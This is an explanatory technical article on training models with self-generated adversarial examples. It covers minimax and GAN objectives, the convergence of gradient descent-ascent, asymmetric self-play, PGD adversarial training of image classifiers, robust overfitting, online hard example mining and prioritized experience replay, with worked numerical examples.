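# Training models on adversarial examples they generate themselves: minimax objectives and hard-example mining

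## Background: adversarial examples, minimax and self-play

Training on self-generated adversarial examples is a family of machine-learning methods in which one part of a model, the challenger, produces inputs that expose weaknesses, and another part, the learner, trains on them. The two parts may be separate branches of one network, or a single language model given different instructions for each role. An ordinary training set stays the same while the model improves, so the model stops learning from more and more of its examples. A challenger can, in principle, keep producing difficult new ones. The methods take their objective from game theory and much of their design from generative adversarial networks (2014) and asymmetric self-play (2017).

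### Basic terms

Many of these systems work in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a very large body of data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the effect of post-training by comparing how two models continued an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had post-training, gave his name and dates in office and stopped.

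A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Under the common logarithmic loss, a classifier has a loss of about 0.1 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives that label a probability of 0.1.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to increase a reward. For qualities that no program can check, such as tone, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score answers. If someone is panicking about a presentation and people preferred a warm reply to a curt one, the reward model should score the warm reply higher. Mathematics often needs no reward model, because a short program can check the answer. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, the program can give 1 to the answer 77 and 0 to anything else.

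A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its sampled answers that are correct. A model that gets 4 of 16 attempts right has a pass rate of 25%.

Pass rates matter because of how the usual training algorithm works. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces each one according to how it scores against the others. For an answer with reward $r_i$, the "advantage" is

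$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model samples eight answers. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6, and the seven wrong ones get about −0.4 each. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem produces no learning signal at all.

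A problem can be too hard to be useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty by training two small mathematics models on easy, medium and hard subsets of the same data. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and a mixture of easy and medium beat the full dataset. When the researchers trained on one problem at a time, some hard problems helped, but many left the model worse than before. This may be because the formula gives a rare correct answer to a hard problem a large advantage, even if the model reached it by luck or by a shortcut. In one geometry problem, the rewarded answer was just the number 40, with no reasoning. The study covered only small models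 and mathematics, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other settings.

An adversarial example is an input that has a correct answer but is chosen because the current model handles it badly. One example is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as a dog after pixel changes too small to see. Another is an algebra problem containing an irrelevant number that the model keeps adding in. An algebra problem with contradictory conditions would not count, because it has no correct answer for the model to learn.

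### The minimax objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a set of examples. A minimax objective lowers the worst loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{c \in C} \; L(\theta, c)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters, $c$ for a challenge, $C$ for the set of challenges the challenger may use, and $L$ for the loss. For any given learner, the challenger searches for the challenge with the highest loss, which is called the inner maximisation. The learner then changes its parameters to make that highest loss as low as possible.

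The two goals can recommend different learners. Take two of them and two challenges, one common and one rare, where the rare challenge makes up 10% of cases:

| | Loss on common challenge | Loss on rare challenge | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Learner B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Learner A has the lower average loss, but B is the minimax choice because its worst loss is 3 and A's is 5. The 10% figure doesn't affect that choice. B would have the lower average loss only if the rare challenge made up more than half of all cases.

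Whether minimax is the right criterion depends on where the rare challenge comes from. An attacker who can pick the input will send the rare challenge every time, so its usual frequency is irrelevant and B is the safer learner. If the rare challenge turns up by chance, choosing B raises the average loss by 1.6 to protect against something that seldom happens.

The answer also depends heavily on what $C$ contains. Suppose we add a third challenge, a garbled question on which both learners lose 10. Both now have a worst loss of 10, so minimax ranks them equally, and a challenger that maximises loss will produce only garbled questions. Practical systems therefore need a validity constraint, a rule or filter meant to keep each challenge meaningful and its stated answer correct. For images, the constraint is often a perturbation budget, which limits how far the challenger may change the original.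 Some systems also replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the learner's own.

A minimax problem is solved at a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side can improve by changing its own choice alone. In the two-challenge table, learner B and the rare challenge form one. Switching to A would raise the loss from 3 to 5, and switching to the common challenge would leave the loss at 3, which gains the challenger nothing. Learner B and the common challenge do not form one, since switching to A would cut the loss to 1. If $x$ is the minimising side's choice and $y$ the maximising side's, a saddle point $(x^*, y^*)$ of a function $f$ satisfies

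$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

A Nash equilibrium extends this idea to a wider class of games, including ones where the players' interests only partly conflict. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two are the same. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has an equilibrium if the players may choose among their options at random. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and even where an equilibrium exists, training still has to find it.

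### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known attempt to train neural networks on a minimax objective. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples such as images. A discriminator $D$ receives a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, and wrote their contest as

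$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a real example. The discriminator raises this quantity by giving high probabilities to real examples and low ones to generated samples. The generator lowers it by producing samples that the discriminator takes for real.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that when both players have unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. They acknowledged that the proof does not cover real networks, which have limited capacity.

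In practice, training also departed from the formula. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would have taken too much computation, so in their experiments the two networks took turns, one step each. Early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with confidence, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient, and so almost no information about how to improve. They therefore gave the generator a different objective, which provides stronger gradients early on. With that change the game is no longer zero-sum, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*.

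Most GAN work aims to produce a good generator and uses the discriminator to train it. Self-challenging systems usually reverse these roles, using the challenger to train the learner.

### Why training can circle the solution

GANs are notoriously unstable to train, and a simple two-player game shows one reason. Let $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The saddle point is $(0, 0)$, because if either number is zero, $f$ is zero whatever the other player does.

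Now let both players learn by gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from (1, 0). The slope of $f$ in the $x$ direction is $y$, and the slope in the $y$ direction is $x$. If the players update simultaneously, each using the other's old position, the rules are

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + 0.1x.$$

The first step leads to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). Squaring and adding the two rules gives

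$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

so the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% at every step, and after 100 steps it has reached about 2.7. Geometrically, each step runs at right angles to the line joining the players' position to the solution, and a straight step off a circle always lands outside it. A smaller step size only slows the drift. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that on games of this type simultaneous updates diverge at any fixed step size.

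If the players alternate instead, $y$ responds to the new value of $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + 0.1x_{\text{new}}.$$

This small change stops the drift. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ stays at 1, so the players move around a slightly squashed circle. They complete a lap about every 63 steps and never get closer to the solution. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating play stays bounded and cycles in zero-sum games of this kind.

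Gidel and colleagues analysed the same $xy$ game and two ways out of it. One is to average the players' positions over time. The average of the alternating path does approach (0, 0), since opposite sides of the circle cancel out. The other is to look ahead: each player computes a trial step, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to move from the original position. With a step of 0.1, the squared distances from the solution are:

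| Update rule | Start | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.01 | 2.70 |
| Alternating | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Look-ahead | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

On real GANs trained to generate small images, averaging and look-ahead variants improved standard quality scores by 4–6%, which is a modest gain.

*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that alternating gradient updates converge faster than simultaneous ones in games where the players choose probabilities over a finite list of options. After $T$ steps, the error of the averaged play shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with alternating updates, against $1/\sqrt{T}$ with simultaneous ones. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every option some probability, and no comparable result covers the large neural networks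 used in practice. If a self-challenging system cycled, the learner would fix one weakness, lose the fix when the challenger moved on, and meet the same weakness again later. Replaying old challenges is one possible remedy.

### Asymmetric self-play

In self-play, copies of one program usually compete at the same task, as in chess or Go. In asymmetric self-play, the two sides do different jobs. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin et al., 2017) introduced a task-setter called Alice and a task-solver called Bob, who take turns controlling the same agent, for example in a maze with a door and a light switch. Alice acts for a while, then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or repeat it after the environment resets.

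The rewards are meant to keep Alice's tasks just beyond Bob's reach. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, then

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Bob does best by finishing quickly, and Alice does best when Bob is slow and Alice was fast. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the time left in the episode. With a limit of 30 steps and $\gamma = 1$, a 5-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 25 − 5 = 20. A 10-step task that Bob fails earns only 20 − 10 = 10, and a 5-step task that Bob completes in 5 steps earns nothing. The best strategy for Alice is therefore the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

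Alice also has to carry out each task before Bob attempts it, which largely solves the validity problem. In an environment that resets exactly, Alice's own actions prove that the task is possible. However, the method works only where the environment can be reset or actions can be (nearly) undone.

In a test on a corridor of 25 positions, Alice's tasks started easy and grew harder as Bob improved. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because it never set a long journey. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' theoretical argument covers only small, fully predictable environments. They argued that at equilibrium Bob can get from any state to any other by the quickest route, which leaves Alice with no reward. Held and colleagues, in a paper of the same year, suggested that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar's group replied that the objection relied on a sudden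 jump in Bob's behaviour, which they thought unlikely in practice.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language-model post-training. The proposer and solver are one model with shared weights. The proposer receives a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question, and the solver samples several answers. Training on mathematics uses no answer key, so the solver earns a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. The proposer earns a reward only if some but not all of the answers agree.

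Their paper calls this a minimax objective, but strictly it is not one, because the proposer earns no reward for a question the solver never gets right. This departure is sensible given how GRPO behaves on impossible problems. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A baseline that rewarded answer format reached 83% and 55%. Most of the gain on equations may therefore come from learning the answer format, but the gain on multiplication is harder to explain that way.

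### Where the challenges come from

Challenges written by the model itself differ in cost and reliability from those written by a person, a fixed program or a separate model.

People can write questions that test what the model does not know, and they can supply trustworthy answers. But they are slow and expensive, and they have to write new questions to keep up as the model improves. Chen and colleagues say they do without such datasets mainly because curating them is laborious.

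A fixed attack program, such as the projected gradient attack on image classifiers, searches for inputs that the current learner gets wrong. Its outputs therefore change as the learner trains, but its search procedure never improves.

A separate model, with its own weights, may be a stronger "teacher" whose questions and answers form a dataset before training starts, or an opponent that trains alongside the learner, as in a GAN. A strong teacher can supply knowledge the learner lacks, but someone must build it first.

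A model trained on self-made challenges learns from material that it, or a branch or copy of it, produces. No stronger model is needed, and the challenges can closely follow the learner's progress. Some designs are borderline. For example, Alice and Bob have the same architecture and control the same agent, but each has its own parameters. The more the two roles share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes. If a model has learned a false rule about fractions, its questions may never expose the error, and a majority vote among its own answers will reward it.

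## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training of image classifiers is the simplest case of training a model on challenges it generates itself, because the challenges come from a fixed search program guided by the classifier's gradients.

### The objective and the budget

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

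$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $S$ the set of perturbations within the budget. Because the maximum is inside the average, the challenger can alter each image but can't choose which image to present. A rare image therefore counts no more than it would in ordinary training.

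Mądry and colleagues limited how far each pixel value could move, a constraint known as an $\ell_\infty$ budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change that small does not turn a cat into a dog, so the original label stays correct without anyone checking it. Other kinds of adversarial input lack such a rule. UniGame, for example, decodes its perturbations into new images, and Self-RedTeam trains a language model against jailbreaks, which are text prompts that get around safety training, so there are no pixel values to limit.

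The objective also guarantees that if the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier on that image. However, using this guarantee requires finding the true maximum of the loss, which is hard because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, the procedure is:

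1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved further than the budget $\varepsilon$ permits, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the resulting image with its original label.

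Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta, y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big).$$

The name is slightly misleading, since the search climbs the loss. It is descent only on the negative of the loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that requires less computation, takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

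### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with weights (2, −1) computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. The input (1, 0.5), whose correct label is +1, gets a score of 1.5. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, so it is also 1.5, and the logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-1.5}) = 0.20$.

The challenger can now change each coordinate by up to 0.2. Lowering the first coordinate reduces the margin because its weight is positive, and raising the second does too because its weight is negative. The worst input is therefore (0.8, 0.7), where the margin falls to 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.34. With a step size of 0.05, PGD reaches this point from the original input in four steps, and clipping then keeps it there.

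In general, the margin of a linear classifier falls by the budget times the sum of the sizes of its weights, here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. This helps explain why invisible changes can do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. With weights of size 0.01, changing one value by that much moves the score by 0.0003, but changing all of them moves it by 0.96.

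### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The loss of a deep network is not linear, but over a small enough budget it is close to linear. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\varepsilon$, and it then contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The worst-case loss is therefore

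$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

To a first approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. It favours classifiers whose loss stays flat around each training image. In the linear example, the gradient of the loss is (−0.36, 0.18). The absolute values of its components add up to about 0.55, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a predicted increase of 0.11, for a worst-case loss of 0.31. The true worst-case loss is higher, at 0.34, because the logistic loss curves upwards.

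The perturbation that maximises the linear approximation of the loss is $\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$, which is the FGSM attack. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, training on FGSM examples therefore amounts to optimising the minimax objective with the loss treated as linear. The penalty constrains the slope only at the original image, so a network can keep the penalty small and still have a loss that rises steeply a short distance away.

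### What Danskin's theorem licenses

The worst perturbation depends on the classifier's weights, so it moves whenever training changes them. It isn't obvious that an update can ignore this movement. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which it can. Let $f(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss changes smoothly with $\theta$ and there is a single worst perturbation $\delta^*$, then

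$$\nabla f(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

If one finds the worst input, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary training step on it, that step follows the gradient of the worst-case loss.

In the linear example, the worst-case margin is $w_1 + 0.5w_2 - 0.2(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. At the weights (2, −1), its gradient with respect to the weights is (1 − 0.2, 0.5 + 0.2), or (0.8, 0.7). The gradient of an ordinary margin is the input itself, so training on the fixed input (0.8, 0.7) pushes the weights in the same direction.

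Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Many contain units whose output has a kink, so the loss is not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also claimed that if several perturbations tie for worst, the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this claim with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

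Reducing the loss on one worst-case perturbation can increase the worst-case loss overall. Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$, and two perturbations produce the losses $a + 2b$ and $a - 2b$. At $a = 1$, $b = 0$, both losses are 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first loss leads to $a = 0.9$, $b = -0.2$, where the second loss is 1.3. Lowering $a$ alone would have reduced both losses. Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, also takes many worst-case perturbations into account when it chooses a step.

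The error seems to matter less in practice than in theory. In the same small case, the second perturbation is then the worst one, and a training step on it leads to $a = 0.8$, $b = 0$, where both losses are 0.8, so the two steps together made progress even though the first did harm. In Latorre and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the new method improved robustness faster early in training, but PGD still did better on networks with the usual kinked units and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling signals between layers). They said that current theory could not explain why. Cevher (2023), one of Latorre's co-authors, likewise remarks in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

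### When the search is too weak

Approximate search has a more serious cost. The loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value may mean that the classifier is robust or merely that the search failed. The guarantee disappears, and training can exploit the gap. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images:

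| Training examples | Clean images | FGSM attack | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples appears almost perfectly robust when tested with FGSM, but it classifies no examples correctly under PGD, a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues explained that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network can overfit.

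A weak search for adversarial examples can be good enough when the perturbation budget is small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared ten-step PGD with N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds random noise first, on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8/255, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 23.8% and N-FGSM gave 22.7%. At 32/255, PGD gave 4.1% and N-FGSM gave 0%. This fits the derivation above, since the linear approximation gets worse as the budget grows.

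Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, pointed out that even a perfect search for the perturbation with the highest loss can miss one that causes a mistake, because the loss is only a smooth substitute for classification error. Suppose there are four classes and the first is correct. One perturbation produces the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), which is a mistake with a loss of 0.71. Another produces (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), which is a correct answer with a loss of 1.35. Maximising the loss selects the second, although only the first is an adversarial example.

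Their alternative, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class to raise that class's score as far as possible above the correct one, then keeps the most successful perturbation. The learner still minimises the ordinary loss, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. BETA also needs more computation per step, because a ten-class problem requires nine searches for every image.

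### Robust accuracy, 2017 to 2026

Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% on CIFAR-10 was far above the 3.5% from ordinary training, though they called it "still far from satisfactory". Their results on MNIST's handwritten digits were much better, at 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack. Larger networks helped. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from ordinary images.

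The value of these figures depends on how close PGD comes to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Later tests broadly support this conjecture, at least for networks trained on PGD examples. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, one such network kept 45.9% accuracy against 40-step PGD and 43.6% against the BETA attack.

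Researchers now usually report results against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from Amini and colleagues, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same 8/255 budget. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson first on the leaderboard, so the ranking may depend on the date. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's survey are from 2024, and a later model may have done better. An attacker can still fool the best of these classifiers on about a quarter of test images, with changes that people would barely notice.

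### The cost in clean accuracy

In the original experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel found that this loss is typical. Robust models were less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, 8.5 on ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models were more accurate than their counterparts, each by 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons matched the architecture approximately. With exact matches only, the gap shrinks to 14 points on CIFAR-100 but grows slightly on CIFAR-10.

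Some of the loss of accuracy on clean images probably follows from the objective. Suppose one feature of an image is always +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. This feature identifies every animal correctly on clean images, but a perturbation of up to 0.2 can turn +0.1 into −0.1, so a classifier that relies on it will fail in the worst case. Adversarial training pushes the classifier to ignore this feature and use features with larger magnitudes, even if they are less reliable.

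Using a stronger attack in training can also lower accuracy on clean images. When Robey and colleagues increased the number of search steps in BETA training from 5 to 10 to 20, accuracy against 40-step PGD rose from 43.9% to 45.2% to 49.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.4% to 82.1%.

But some of this loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that changing the perturbation strength has very little effect on robustness for training images near the boundary between two classes. If so, full-strength attacks on those images may reduce accuracy with almost no gain in robustness. Another option is to combine models. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, came closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary model among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at the 8/255 budget, trailing it by 4.3 points.

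### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD overfits severely, even though PGD creates new adversarial examples each time training returns to an image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack. Robust error fell to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on adversarial training examples kept falling.

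They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result varied a lot between epochs, but it deteriorated by far more than that variation. A likely reason for the general pattern is that the new examples are all tiny alterations of the same training images. The network can memorise how to handle small changes to each of those images without learning anything that transfers to unseen ones.

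The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES, a newer method that explicitly balances clean and robust error. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all of the recent algorithmic gains. They chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes their result look somewhat better than it should, but the TRADES figure had the same flaw. Standard remedies such as penalising large weights or blending training images did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images did better, and its results still varied widely between epochs.

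Robey and colleagues instead attribute the late decline in robust accuracy to the challenger's objective. They used separate validation images to choose each network's best checkpoint. Against 40-step PGD, the accuracy of a network trained with ten-step PGD fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at the end of training. With ten-step BETA, which corrects the objective, it fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. The correction therefore prevented almost all of the decline but did not raise the peak. The comparison covers one architecture on CIFAR-10, so it's too early to treat the wrong objective as the general cause.

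### Attacks outside the budget

Adversarial training gives little assurance of robustness to perturbations outside those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on pixel changes of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then tested it against larger ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded 0.3.

The network's first layer suggests why. It had learned to use only three of its 32 filters, each of which set pixel values below some threshold to zero. These filters remove a perturbation that leaves a dark pixel below the threshold, but not one large enough to push it above. The defence was therefore fitted to that perturbation budget and to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

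Training with a larger budget is an obvious response, but robust accuracy falls quickly. On CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports the following results for ten-step PGD training under AutoAttack:

| Budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.5% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half of the full range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A budget that large no longer ensures that the original label is still correct.

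Adversarial training against one type of perturbation may not protect a classifier against others. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, yet the animal in it is still obvious. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) claims that adversarial training gives good empirical robustness only "against the $\ell_p$ perturbation model it was trained against", and proposes training against several kinds of budget together. Other researchers have added image transformations such as rotations to the training. These extensions cover more types of perturbation, but someone still has to decide in advance which ones to include.

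## Hard-example mining and replay buffers

Hard-example mining selects difficult examples that already exist, whereas adversarial training constructs new ones by altering pixels. A mining algorithm searches a collection of unaltered photographs for the ones the classifier gets wrong. It needs no perturbation budget, because each example keeps its original content and label. However, it can find only the weaknesses that examples in the collection expose. Some self-challenging systems combine the two approaches. UniGame stores hard examples it generates in a buffer, and eva, in which a language model writes its own instruction prompts, keeps a similar buffer of prompts.

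### Online hard example mining

Researchers have mined hard examples since at least the mid-1990s, when Sung and Poggio trained a face detector and repeatedly expanded its training set with background patches it mistook for faces. Object detection suits the method because most of an image is background. A detector that slides a window over every position may evaluate 100,000 background regions for each object.

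The older algorithms alternated between two phases. They froze the model while they collected hard examples from tens or hundreds of images, then trained it on that collection. Deep networks learn through hundreds of thousands of small updates, so repeated freezing would slow them down badly. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, fitted the selection into each update instead. Their algorithm, OHEM, works as follows:

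1. Take two images, which have about 4,000 candidate regions between them.
2. Compute the network's current loss on every region.
3. Pick the region with the highest loss and discard any lower-loss regions that overlap it heavily. Repeat with the regions that remain.
4. Keep the 64 hardest regions from each image.
5. Update the network on those 128 regions only.

The third step matters because overlapping boxes around the same mistake have similar losses. Without it, a few mistakes could fill the batch.

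OHEM replaced two hand-written rules in Fast R-CNN, the detector it was built on. One rule reserved a quarter of each batch for objects, and the other excluded background regions that barely overlapped an object. OHEM needs neither rule because the loss on an under-sampled class rises until the algorithm selects it again.

On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, OHEM raised mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, from 67.2 to 69.9. On the harder COCO benchmark, the score rose from 19.7 to 22.6. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a much larger batch of 2,048 regions without selecting any by difficulty, which scored 68.7 on VOC. Mining therefore gained only about a point over using more regions. This is unsurprising, because easy regions have a low loss and hardly affect the update.

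### Prioritized experience replay

OHEM computes every loss from scratch and then discards the regions. This is often impractical in reinforcement learning, because an agent has to act in its environment to get each example. Many agents therefore store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it several times. For an agent playing an Atari game, each stored record, or transition, contains a situation $s$, the action $a$ the agent took, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$.

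A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward after an action. Its temporal-difference error measures how far the prediction was from what happened next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose the network predicted 2, the agent received a reward of 1, and the best prediction from the next situation is 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 1 + 3.6 − 2 = 2.6.

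Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, used the size of this error to decide what to replay. One version of their method gives transition $i$ the priority $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and samples it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, every transition is equally likely to be replayed. Larger values favour transitions with large errors. A new transition starts with the highest priority in the buffer, and the algorithm updates the priority whenever it replays that transition.

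Sampling this way biases training, because the buffer's hard transitions now count for more than their share. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each update by a weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions. Take a buffer of four transitions with priorities 5, 1, 1 and 1, and let $\alpha = 1$. The hard transition has a probability of 5/8 and the others 1/8 each. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.4 and 2. Multiplying probability by weight gives 0.25 for every transition, exactly as in uniform sampling. The hard transition still benefits, because the network takes frequent small steps on it instead of rare large ones, and small steps are less likely to overshoot. In practice, the algorithm also divides all weights by the largest one, so that they only ever shrink an update.

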